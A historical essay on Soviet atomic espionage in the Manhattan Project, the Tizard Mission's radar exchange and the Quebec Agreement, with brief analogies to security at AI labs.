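An informant in the civil service told Moscow about Britain's secret 1941 decision to start research on a bomb within days of its being made, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Klaus Fuchs joined the research that year and volunteered his services by telling a German Communist Party leader that he had information of interest to Soviet intelligence. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* cites a Soviet file that dates his first delivery to September 1941.

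The official narrative that FAS publishes says Fuchs first passed his knowledge of the bomb to the Soviets in June 1945, nearly four years later. The date may refer only to what he learned at Los Alamos. Even so, the narrative omits about 570 pages he handed over between 1941 and 1943, covering most of Britain's research on the bomb.

For a couple of years Britain was also Moscow's main source on the American project, because the British and American governments exchanged information. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Moscow gave KGB officers in the United States the names of people to approach, but at first every approach failed.

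Fuchs went to New York with a British team at the end of 1943. He worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Gaseous diffusion became the only separation method Oak Ridge used after the war. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that Fuchs was one of three Britons with complete access to this work. His courier, Harry Gold, carried his papers to Soviet officials in New York.

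### Berkeley and Chicago

In October 1942 a leading West Coast communist advised a party member at the Berkeley laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about its secret work. This man and other sympathizers passed information to party officials, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. American agents knew of the leak by February 1943. The group may have had little to pass on. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist whom Congress later investigated as a member of the group, lost access to the project before he learned any of its secrets, according to The MIT Press Reader.

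According to FAS, another leak occurred at Berkeley less than a year after the Army had broken up the first group. A scientist told Soviet consular officials about the reactor process, some chemistry and the recent arrival of British colleagues. The Army had the laboratory dismiss the scientist, and the Soviets made no further known attempts there.

The Chicago case looks similar in FAS's account. By early 1944 a Soviet agent had contacts among employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory. The FBI learned of him in April, after he had sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. Going by those dates, detection took a few months.

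Haynes and the historian Harvey Klehr, writing in The MIT Press Reader, describe an operation that had been running much longer. Its agent was Arthur Adams, a GRU officer who had entered the United States in 1938 posing as a Canadian. He met Clarence Hiskey, a chemist with communist sympathies, in the fall of 1941. In March 1942 Hiskey, then at Columbia University, told a friend that he was working on a powerful radioactive bomb. The friend, a Soviet courier, reported the conversation to Moscow. The Army set up the Manhattan District three months later, so Soviet intelligence had penetrated the American project before the Army's security organization existed.

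Nobody knows what Hiskey gave Adams before 1944. In June 1944 Moscow received a letter from Adams with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages to a senior manager of the Soviet bomb project. The material was uneven, and the letter wrongly placed one of the project's plants in Mississippi. Some of the material may have come from a source other than Hiskey, because hotel records show that Adams visited Chicago at least eight times before Hiskey moved there in October 1943.

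The Army began following Hiskey in 1944 after a tip that he was a communist, and saw him meet Adams. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and sent him to a base in northern Canada. On the way, an investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of notes outlining the whole project. The FBI started watching Adams in late August and searched his hotel room in October. In November he put a heavy suitcase into the Soviet acting consul's car. Klehr and Haynes believe the suitcase held his last atomic material. He finally escaped FBI surveillance in January 1946 and reached the Soviet Union.

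The government never prosecuted either man for espionage. Officials feared publicizing the bomb and did not want to strain relations with an ally, and much of their evidence came from illegal searches.

The Manhattan District claimed to have stopped every substantial loss of information. Aftergood calls this claim mistaken, and it is wrong about both Los Alamos and Chicago. The project's staff did not know that they had spies at Los Alamos. They did know about the spying at Chicago, but Adams had sent Moscow thousands of pages by the time the FBI began to watch him.

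### Four spies at Los Alamos

The project's security staff tapped telephones and read mail at Los Alamos but caught no spies there (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). FAS says counterintelligence agents learned of the espionage in the late summer of 1945. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases, since Fuchs was the first of the four to be identified, in 1949.

Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that the laboratory had withheld no weapons information from him, and he also learned its early ideas about a hydrogen bomb. In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) argues that Fuchs was nearly unique among the senior researchers in understanding both how to design the weapon and how to produce its material. He had earlier worked out the theory of the diffusion plant's control system in New York.

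In early 1947, Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation in talks on controlling atomic energy, reportedly told Congress that Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that could only have come from secret information. Investigators did not identify Fuchs until two years later, with the help of the Venona decrypts. By then he was a senior scientist at Harwell, in Britain, where he had kept spying until early 1949. He confessed after several interviews with an MI5 officer, who had led him to believe that he could keep his job.

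Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in late 1944. He said only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, but other countries would have it too, so the Soviets needed to keep up to avoid being blackmailed at a peace conference. He gave them an important update on the plutonium bomb and, by May 1945, information on separating uranium isotopes. The FBI learned about him in the early 1950s, about six years after he started, according to Pruitt's survey of atomic spies for History.com. Hall did not confess, and the government let him go because it could not use decrypted Soviet messages in court without revealing them.

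David Greenglass, an Army machinist who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, came to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. Because of compartmentalization, he did not know that he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had learned it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him.

Greenglass supplied sketches of the molds for the bomb's explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct a blast inward. He also listed the scientists at Los Alamos and suggested people who might agree to spy. But he had no scientific training and could not provide the mathematical formula for the lenses that a Soviet official requested. Gold later offered to visit him again on a trip to see Fuchs, but Gold's superior said it was not worth the trouble. Fuchs eventually described Gold to the FBI, and Gold helped its agents find Greenglass. They arrested him in June 1950, more than five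 years after he began spying.

The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public until 2019, when Klehr and Haynes identified him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* from FBI files and notes from the KGB archives. Seborer, an Army technician from a communist family, worked at Oak Ridge and then, from December 1944, at Los Alamos. Two of his brothers apparently belonged to the same Soviet network.

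What Seborer passed on is uncertain. His contact, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York, claimed Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but according to a KGB message of the time, his group had hardly been used. He may have worked for the GRU earlier, and the Soviet government gave him a medal in 1964, so he probably supplied something useful.

Carr tries to narrow down what Seborer could have passed on by looking at his assignments. Seborer's unit developed the electrical circuit that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously, and he later joined a division that assembled weapons. He might have seen other papers, because laboratory rules allowed staff to leave safes open during working hours if an authorized person was watching them. But Carr doubts he could have obtained critical documents from other divisions, and thinks what he knew was roughly as valuable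 as what Greenglass knew. Carr disputes a New York Times report that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies, and Carr's assessment seems more persuasive.

The FBI first heard of Seborer's spying in 1954 and 1955, when a lawyer confided in a fellow communist who was an FBI informant. Seborer had left the United States in 1951. The FBI could not investigate him openly without endangering the informant, who was one of its best sources on the Communist Party.

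### Oak Ridge, Dayton and Canada

George Koval was a trained GRU officer rather than a recruited sympathizer. Born in Iowa to immigrants who believed in socialism, he moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, earned a degree in chemical technology in Moscow and returned to the United States in 1940 to spy on weapons research. The US Army drafted him in 1943, trained him and sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944. It apparently made only a cursory check of his background.

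Koval measured radiation at Oak Ridge, a job that gave him a top-secret clearance and free access to the site. Within months he passed information about its plants to a Soviet contact, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the bomb's initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. The GRU could hardly have arranged these postings, which the historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls "just a lucky hit". Koval returned to Moscow in 1948, and the FBI began to uncover his role in 1954, about ten years after he started spying at Oak Ridge.

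The Soviets also obtained designs for an Oak Ridge plant from Russell McNutt, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes.

GRU officers at the Soviet embassy in Canada sought out the British physicist Alan Nunn May because they knew he was a communist and an important atomic scientist. He had joined the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal in January 1943. He had also visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Shortly before the end of the war, he gave a Soviet officer uranium samples and a report on atomic energy. He later said that most of his information was about to be published anyway, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not believe him because he had known far more than was public even by 1951.

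May's spying probably went undetected for only months. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, defected in September 1945 with papers that led to May's arrest early the next year.

### How the spies came to light

| Spy or group | First known passing | Identified | Approximate lag | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | September 1941 | 1949 | 8 years | Decrypted cables |
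| Hiskey | March 1942 | 1944 | 2 years | A tip, then surveillance |
| Berkeley group | After October 1942 | Early 1943 | 4 months or less | FBI and Army investigation |
| Koval | Late 1944 | 1954 or later | 10 years | Inquiry into another suspect |
| Hall | Late 1944 | Early 1950s | 6 years | Decrypted cables |
| Greenglass | Around January 1945 | June 1950 | 5 years | Fuchs's and Gold's confessions |
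| Seborer | 1945 or earlier | 1954–1955 | 10 years | FBI informant |
| Nunn May | 1945 | September 1945 | Less than a year | Soviet defector |

The lag was five years or more in five of the eight cases. Nunn May's, one of the three shorter ones, depended on Gouzenko's decision to defect.

Wartime investigators did best when spies had visible ties to communists. The Berkeley group reported through Communist Party officials, and Hiskey had been so outspoken that former professors remembered him as "an out-and-out Red". Fuchs was much more careful and gave agents looking for careless or outspoken employees no reason to notice him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that he had a reputation for scrupulously obeying security rules and that he avoided talking about politics.

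American leaders had little idea how much the Soviets knew. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin about a powerful new bomb. Stalin showed no particular interest, and Secretary of State James Byrnes thought Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance.

The Soviet Union lost its Los Alamos sources mainly because the war ended and they left for other work. Hall went to graduate school, and Greenglass returned to New York. In October 1948 Moscow complained to an officer in New York that its atomic intelligence had become unsatisfactory. Moscow had apparently failed to replace its wartime spies. The FBI's investigations of atomic workers from 1947 and the disruption of Soviet networks after the defections of 1945 may both have contributed.

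### The spy rate and the spies' motives

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the spies at less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees. The true share was probably much lower, since even 20 spies would have been under 0.02% of the project's peak workforce.

The rate was much higher among people with access to the most important information. By the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's estimate, about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping information of vital importance. If that group numbered 500, Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May alone made up 0.6% of it, close to the 0.5% that Dean uses for AI labs. The committee noted that Soviet intelligence had mostly ignored ordinary employees and concentrated on a few insiders.

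Ideology was the spies' main motive. The Soviets paid some of them, but the sums were small. Nunn May took $500 and Greenglass $850, and money may have been a real inducement only for Greenglass. The KGB used payments partly to bind its sources, since a spy who had accepted money would find it harder to claim innocent motives. Fuchs said he took money to prove his loyalty. Greenglass and Seborer also worked with relatives, and Fuchs's sister arranged contacts with his courier.

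Fuchs and Hall volunteered, so defenses against Soviet recruiters would not have stopped them. The KGB's early failures in the United States suggest that many scientists would refuse an approach from a stranger, but the agency needed only a few volunteers.

### Why a second source mattered

The most valuable secret was probably the design of the plutonium bomb. A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another so that together they exceed this amount. That method does not work with plutonium, so the Americans surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that squeezed it from all sides, which is called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the material needed to a quarter.

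The implosion design suited the Soviet Union because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium in reactors, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The leak of the implosion design therefore weakened the Western allies' attempt to stop the Soviets by controlling the ore.

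According to the Department of Energy, the Soviets received the design from both Fuchs and Hall, who did not know about each other. Hall's material was useful even where it repeated Fuchs's, because a single description might have contained errors or been an FBI trap, and two matching descriptions made both less likely. This mattered to Soviet scientists who had reason to believe that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

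Fuchs's information on uranium could also help the Soviets avoid trying several separation processes. The Americans had built three plants for separating uranium-235, each using a different process, because they did not know which would work best. The Soviets could learn a good deal from Fuchs about the process that worked best.

### How much time it saved

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union range from almost none to ten years.

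- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said at least 18 months.
- The Nuclear Museum cites experts who credit Fuchs alone with one to two years.
- David Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952 for a Soviet bomb without espionage implies two to three years.
- William Laurence, the New York Times science writer, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten.
- Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether they saved any time at all.

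The committee based its figure on an incomplete list of spies. It counted Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Canadian laboratory who defected to the Soviet Union in 1950. It had no proof that Pontecorvo had passed any information before he left, and it omitted Hall, Koval and Seborer. Laurence wrote amid the shock of Fuchs's exposure, and his upper figure is hard to reconcile with the quality of Soviet physics.

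Holloway, who studied the Soviet program itself, argues that its scientists could make good use of the intelligence because they were already advanced, and that they would have built a bomb without it. He thinks espionage would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts his estimate but notes that it seems to be an informed guess rather than a detailed reconstruction.

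Gordin's doubts rest on how the Soviets used the material. They did not trust it, so they repeated measurements, checked calculations and adapted designs. This took a great deal of work, some of which they would have had to do even without spies. But Gordin grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". The Soviets knew an implosion bomb could work and were less likely to lose years to a bad choice.

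The essay replies that checking a design should generally be easier than inventing one. This is a good argument that the intelligence saved some time, but it doesn't establish how much. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, also thought the help was substantial. He wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. A saving of one to three years fits this evidence best.

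Even if espionage sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, the consequences may have been large. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans. If the Soviet test had come in 1951 or 1952, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. But Stalin had other reasons for changing his mind, so espionage was at most one cause of the war.

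### Germany and Japan

Secrecy held much better against the Axis powers, the enemies it was first meant for. In early 1944 the committee overseeing the project reported finding no Axis espionage against the project, although there had been "suspicious indications". FAS says no evidence of such spying emerged during the rest of the war. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that the project had stayed largely hidden from Germany and Japan.

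The Axis came closest to disrupting the work by accident. Japan was sending bomb-carrying balloons across the Pacific, and on 10 March 1945 one struck a power line in the Pacific Northwest. The surge briefly shut down all three reactors at Hanford. The balloon's bombs did not explode, and none of the balloons seems to have been aimed at the site.

There is little sign that either country seriously tried to penetrate the project. Project leaders had expected a vigorous German espionage campaign, partly because Allied intelligence suggested in early 1944 that Germany's bomb work might be well advanced. But that work had foundered in 1942, so German intelligence had less reason to look for an American equivalent.

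Germany would also have found it hard to recruit Allied physicists, because many of the leading ones were refugees from fascism. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was an ally and had committed sympathizers among Western scientists.

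## Sharing secrets with allies: the Tizard Mission and the atomic exchange

Much of the Soviets' early intelligence on the American bomb project came through Britain, because Britain and the United States were exchanging atomic research. A program's security therefore depended partly on its allies' security. Britain had faced this problem in the summer of 1940, when it considered giving its best radar secret to the United States, which was still neutral.

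### Why the magnetron mattered

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 328 yards in a millionth of a second (Baxter, *Scientists Against Time*, 1968), so an echo that returns after that time has come from an object 164 yards away. To find the object's direction, the operator sweeps a beam across the sky or sea and notes where the echo is strongest. A narrow beam gives a more exact direction and can distinguish two aircraft that a wide beam would show as one.

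Precise radar could fit in an aircraft only if it used short waves, because the width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With 10-centimeter waves, a dish one meter across produces a beam about six degrees wide. British engineers already had effective sets that used 1.5-meter waves, but an equally narrow beam at that wavelength would have needed an antenna 15 meters across, wider than a Spitfire's wingspan.

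British, German and American engineers all understood this, but none could generate enough power at such short wavelengths. The best American tube, the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimeters. In February 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, built the cavity magnetron, a tube in which electrons sweep past a ring of holes in a metal block and set up strong short-wave oscillations. It produced about a thousand times as much power as the klystron. This extended a radar's range by a factor of only 5.6, because the returning echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, but it was enough to make short-wave radar practical. By August British researchers were using a magnetron to track aircraft in flight.

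British factories were too busy with urgent war orders to exploit the magnetron fully. American factories had the capacity, but using them meant telling the Americans how it worked.

### The argument in London

Lord Lothian, the British ambassador in Washington, had already proposed an exchange of secrets when the physiologist Archibald Hill joined the embassy in May 1940 to explore the idea. According to Baxter, officials in London were reluctant to share information with a neutral country because they thought Britain had more to give than to gain and doubted that Americans could keep secrets while their country was not at war. Hill had no authority to disclose anything, so he went home to press for a decision.

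Henry Tizard, a scientist who had overseen the early development of British radar, wanted to give the information away and rely on American industry to use it. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, and Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, disagreed at first. The fall of France in June made American production much more urgent, and Churchill eventually approved the mission.

In July Lothian put the offer to President Roosevelt in a letter quoted in *World War II British scientific establishment*, an online history. He proposed sending a small secret mission, to reduce the risk of the information reaching Germany. Britain would give full details of its equipment without requiring anything in return, but "would greatly appreciate it" if the Americans did the same. Roosevelt agreed before the end of the month.

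### The journey and the disclosures

Tizard flew ahead in August. The other members put their documents in a lockable metal box. Edward Bowen, a radar scientist, took charge of the box and one of the first twelve production prototypes of the magnetron. Security on the way to the ship was poor. Bowen kept the box under his hotel bed overnight, had it strapped to the roof of a taxi, and nearly lost sight of it at London's Euston Station when a porter hurried away with it. The Army provided an escort only in Liverpool. German submarines were hunting British ships in the Atlantic, and WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) notes that some of the papers were the only copies. The ship reached Halifax, Canada, on 6 September, and the whole team was in Washington by 12 September.

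The NDRC, the civilian committee that also ran the early uranium work, could not disclose military secrets to the British visitors until the Army gave permission on 12 September. The Navy gave more limited permission four days later.

On 19 September the two sides met in the Washington hotel apartment of Alfred Loomis, a lawyer and amateur physicist who chaired the NDRC's Microwave Committee. The British described their secret long-wave radar, which they thought the Americans lacked, and learned that the US Navy had been keeping a nearly identical set secret from them. The Americans then admitted that their short-wave research had stalled for lack of a powerful transmitter, and Bowen and his colleague John Cockcroft told them about the magnetron. Baxter dates the magnetron's first showing to 28–29 September at Loomis's country laboratory, but that was probably a follow-up meeting.

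Bell Telephone Laboratories measured the device's output at about 15 kilowatts. Its engineers then X-rayed it and found eight holes where the British drawings showed six. A British tube expert, reached by transatlantic cable, recalled that he had varied the number of holes among the prototypes and had no time to correct the drawings. Bell copied the sample. With only the drawings, the Americans would have built a slightly different tube and might have lost time working out why its results did not match.

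Bell made its first 30 magnetrons in October 1940, and American production passed a million by the end of the war. Baxter called the magnetron the "most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". He judged that the British gave more than they received in the early days, as officials in London had predicted. Roosevelt refused to share the Norden bombsight, an American device for aiming bombs, unless the British could show that Germany had something similar. Tizard asked for its outside dimensions so that the British could adapt their bombers to carry it in case Roosevelt changed his mind.

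The mission could disclose only what its members knew. Tizard told Vannevar Bush, then the NDRC's chairman, that Britain was working seriously on jet engines, but Tizard apparently did not know the details. Bush did not realize how far ahead the British were until 1941.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The British visitors urged the NDRC to set up a large laboratory for short-wave radar. The NDRC had no power to run one itself, so it looked for a contractor. On 18 October the Microwave Committee voted for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had experienced staff and was close to the sea and an airport. Research began on 10 November, about seven weeks after the meeting in Loomis's apartment.

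The staff had their first test system working on an MIT roof on 4 January 1941, and it picked up echoes from buildings across the river in Boston. Its separate antennas for sending and receiving would not have fitted in an aircraft, but six days later the team had a single-antenna version. An experimental set flew in a bomber on 10 March, and on a flight later that month, a set detected surfaced submarines three miles away.

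Production was slower, and according to Baxter, every radar set issued to American forces before 1942 still used longer waves. The laboratory's first priority had been a set for night fighters defending Britain, but the worst of the German bombing was over before such sets were in production. The new radar was more useful later, against submarines and for bombing through clouds.

The laboratory grew from about 30 physicists in December 1940 to more than 1,000 staff by the end of 1942 and 3,897 in August 1945, of whom 1,189 were scientists and engineers. It designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war, according to AIP.

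Its security arrangements were quick and simple. The founders called it the Radiation Laboratory, after Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, to suggest that it did nuclear physics, which seemed harmless in 1940. As cover for recruiting, they used a real conference on applied nuclear physics that brought about 600 scientists to Boston in late October. About two dozen recruits signed secrecy agreements over lunch at a private club before hearing what the laboratory would do. Work began in a secured area just off MIT's main corridor. MIT was responsible for guarding the site, and the NDRC's general rules on clearances and classified papers applied.

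The laboratory had a cover name, secrecy agreements, rules and a closed site within about a month of the committee's vote. This was faster than the 18 to 20 months the Army later needed for the bomb project, but the laboratory had no investigators of its own comparable to Lansdale's network. It was also open internally. Any staff member could take a technical problem to Isidor Rabi, who headed research, and by early 1945 about 50 military officers were visiting each day.

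In a secret report on the NDRC's first year, Bush told Roosevelt that no leak of important information had come to light under its 200 contracts. That was weak evidence, because the NDRC relied heavily on contractors to police themselves. In February 1942, Lansdale walked around Lawrence's laboratory and found how careless one contractor had become. Germany did eventually get magnetrons, but from crashed aircraft.

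### Keeping the exchange going

The British hesitated again that winter. The NDRC wanted an office in London, but the British did not invite it to open one until 20 January 1941. James Conant, one of the NDRC's leaders, arrived in March. Days later Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act, which allowed the United States to supply Britain's war effort, and Baxter reports that British reluctance then disappeared. Twenty-six American scientists visited in the office's first nine months.

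When the White House announced Conant's trip to the press, the public learned for the first time that the United States and Britain were exchanging scientific information. German propagandists responded that Conant was going to help Britain start gas warfare. The two governments could safely reveal the exchange because its value lay in technical details, which they kept secret.

### The atomic exchange

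Members of the Tizard Mission also told Enrico Fermi that physicists in Birmingham thought a few kilograms of uranium-235 might make a bomb, but Fermi doubted it. In its November 1940 report, the mission judged that reactor research was probably irrelevant to the war.

In 1941 a British scientific committee code-named MAUD concluded that an atomic bomb was practical and could be ready by the end of 1943. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, writes that the British passed the report to Roosevelt's science advisers and that it spurred them to act. On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that they "correspond or converse" about the subject. Churchill did not agree until December.

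Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Roosevelt's home in June 1942, by which time the Americans were taking over most of the work. The two leaders agreed to share information without restriction but wrote nothing down, so American officials could be ignorant of the promise, or pretend to be. That December, in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942), the committee overseeing the project asked for clear instructions on what to exchange with the British.

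The Americans applied the need-to-know rule to an ally. Bush explained that they would give information to people in either country who could use it immediately for the war, but not to people who wanted it out of general interest or for postwar purposes. He argued that wider sharing would reduce security without helping the war effort.

The British suspected the Americans of a commercial motive. According to Kimball, Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, told the British that some American officials expected to return to big business after the war and wanted to control the commercial uses of atomic energy. The Americans suspected Britain of trying to profit cheaply from an enormous American investment.

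In practice, information flowed mostly toward Washington. In February 1943 Churchill cabled Hopkins to complain that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs", and reminded him of a promise to put the matter right (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). In May Churchill brought studies of an independent British bomb project to Washington, and Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to restore the exchange. Bush and a British minister, Sir John Anderson, then worked out terms.

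### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and from using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it without the other's consent. It also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

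A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. The rules for exchanging information depended on what people did:

- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything.
- Scientists doing research could exchange information fully with people in the other country who were working on the same part of the subject.
- For the design, building and running of large plants, the committee would approve separate arrangements in each case.

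The third rule gave Groves room to limit what the British saw. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, he used such loopholes to enforce compartmentalization, and negotiations over the details lasted until December. The new procedures took effect on 14 December 1943, almost four months after the signing. By then British scientists had already started work in the United States, and another group, including Klaus Fuchs, was just arriving.

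Roosevelt and Churchill kept the agreement so secret that the secrecy eventually damaged the alliance the agreement was meant to secure. The US Congress did not learn of it until 1947. In September 1944 the two leaders made a second agreement, at Roosevelt's home, to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photograph of the second agreement, which a trusted officer had flown out to Churchill.

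In 1946 Congress ended the exchange by passing the Atomic Energy Act, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Kimball describes Congress and President Truman as either ignorant or dismissive of the wartime agreements. A later American policy paper, published by the Office of the Historian, argued that the Quebec Agreement's only purpose had been to finish the weapon as early as possible during the war.

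### What sharing gained and risked

By sharing the magnetron, Britain quickly gained a new laboratory and mass production that it could not have managed alone. The gain from the atomic exchange is harder to measure. The British report of 1941 helped persuade the Americans to take the bomb seriously, and British scientists later contributed expertise. But by 1943 the American project was so large that it would probably have succeeded without them, perhaps somewhat later.

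Sharing a secret with an ally adds risk because a spy in either country can give it away. If one country has a 90% chance of keeping a secret and the other has a 70% chance, and their failures are independent, the chance that both keep it is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, which is lower than either country's chance alone. Two AI labs that pooled their algorithmic secrets would face the same problem. Limiting what each partner receives reduces the damage, since a spy can pass on only what has reached that partner.

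The bomb project depended on three governments' security systems. Fuchs joined it on a British clearance, and Alan Nunn May learned about American reactors while based at the laboratory in Montreal. British secrets were also at risk, because any British work that reached Los Alamos was open to Ted Hall, whom the Americans had cleared.

The restrictions of 1942 and 1943 probably protected some American secrets from Soviet spies in Britain. That was partly luck, because the officials who imposed them were also thinking about postwar industry and did not know that Fuchs was a spy. But the restrictions also prevented British scientists from helping with much of the American work.

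The Quebec rules controlled what information was shared much more carefully than who received it. Fuchs's work on gaseous diffusion came under the strictest of the three rules because it concerned a large plant, yet he gained complete access to it. American and British officials spent almost four months negotiating what information the visitors could see, which might have been long enough for the Americans to investigate the visitors. An American investigation could still have missed Fuchs's past, which was recorded mainly in MI5's files. To avoid relying on Britain's judgment of him, the Americans would have needed to see the evidence behind it.

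### The ally left out

Britain and the United States did not officially tell the Soviet Union about the bomb until July 1945, although the three had been allies since 1941. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither country could tell the Soviets without the other's consent.

By then the secret had long been out. Kimball writes that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. Roosevelt still kept up official secrecy toward a government he knew was at least partly informed. He may have feared that admitting the project existed would lead Stalin to demand access, or he may have seen little point in discussing an untested weapon.

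In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the world about the bomb before it damaged postwar relations. Stimson and Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, saw some merit in international control. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy". They also wrongly suspected that Bohr had leaked information to the Soviets.

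Kimball blames their decision on hubris and thinks international control might have prevented some of today's nuclear dangers. He also concedes a difficulty with Bohr's proposal. If Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb but refused to share the details, Stalin would have remained suspicious and the two might have quarreled openly. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, though by then the Americans had used the bomb, and the plan would have left them as the only country able to make one.

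Withholding the bomb from the Soviet Union had some technical benefit. Soviet scientists had to check the spies' material themselves and had no allied engineers to question, whereas the Americans had been able to cable Britain about the extra holes in the magnetron.

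## How radar secrets were lost in combat and to spies

Germany got a British magnetron in February 1943 by shooting down the bomber that carried it. A device's design stays secret only until the enemy recovers a working example, so commanders had to decide whether using each new device was worth revealing it. They sometimes held back devices that the enemy already knew about. Meanwhile, American engineers at weapons factories were copying the plans for the Soviet Union.

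### The argument over H2S

H2S was a radar that mapped the ground beneath a bomber. The Royal Air Force's Bomber Command attacked Germany mostly at night and often missed its targets by miles. Radio beacons in Britain could guide aircraft only out to about 220 miles, far enough to reach the industrial Ruhr but not Berlin. H2S had no such limit because the aircraft carried it. Buildings return stronger echoes than open land or water, so a town appeared on the screen as a bright patch.

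The set depended on the magnetron, a solid copper block that a small demolition charge would probably not destroy. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, therefore wanted to use the klystron, a more fragile tube, instead. In tests, klystron sets had 20 to 30 times less power than magnetron sets and could find a town from only 10 miles away, compared with 35 miles.

Opponents of flying the magnetron over Germany feared that the Germans would build detectors for its signals and then copy the radar for their own night fighters. The H2S designers, led by the physicist Bernard Lovell, replied that a German copy would take about two years and that Germany might already be working on one. Churchill sided with the designers on 15 September 1942.

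Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, had a much easier choice. German submarines could detect its older radar but not the new short-wave radar, and a patrol aircraft that crashed would probably sink with its magnetron.

By 1 January 1943 only 24 bombers had H2S. On the night of 30 January, 13 bombers used it to mark targets in Hamburg for 100 others. Three nights later, during a raid on Cologne, a German night fighter shot down an H2S bomber near Rotterdam. German technicians salvaged all of the H2S set except the display.

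### What Germany did with the captured set

Germany had just given up on this kind of radar. Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, explains that Hitler had ordered an end to projects that could not reach the front within six months. The head of radar development at Telefunken, a leading electronics firm, also believed that targets would reflect such short waves like a mirror, returning too little energy to the receiver. Germany closed its laboratories for these waves in November 1942, and the air ministry declared the decision irrevocable on 15 January 1943, 19 days before the bomber crashed.

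The magnetron was not entirely new to the Germans. Lovell's *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron* describes a German report of February 1943 that called the magnetron a copy of a Russian patent. Soviet engineers had built similar tubes in the 1930s and published their work in 1940. Britain's main secret, which the wreck revealed, was that it had turned the idea into a sealed, powerful tube that worked in an aircraft.

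*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) traces Germany's response through the minutes of the committee that ran it.

| Date | German progress | Time since capture |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 1943 | The committee meets for the first time | Under 3 weeks |
| 17 March 1943 | Engineers have apparently copied the magnetron | 6 weeks |
| 1 June 1943 | The committee sees the first copied H2S set, almost complete | 4 months |
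| 11 September 1943 | An airborne detector makes its first test flight | 7 months |
| November 1943 | German forces track bombers by their H2S signals | 9–10 months |
| Spring 1945 | A few night fighters carry a German magnetron radar | About 26 months |

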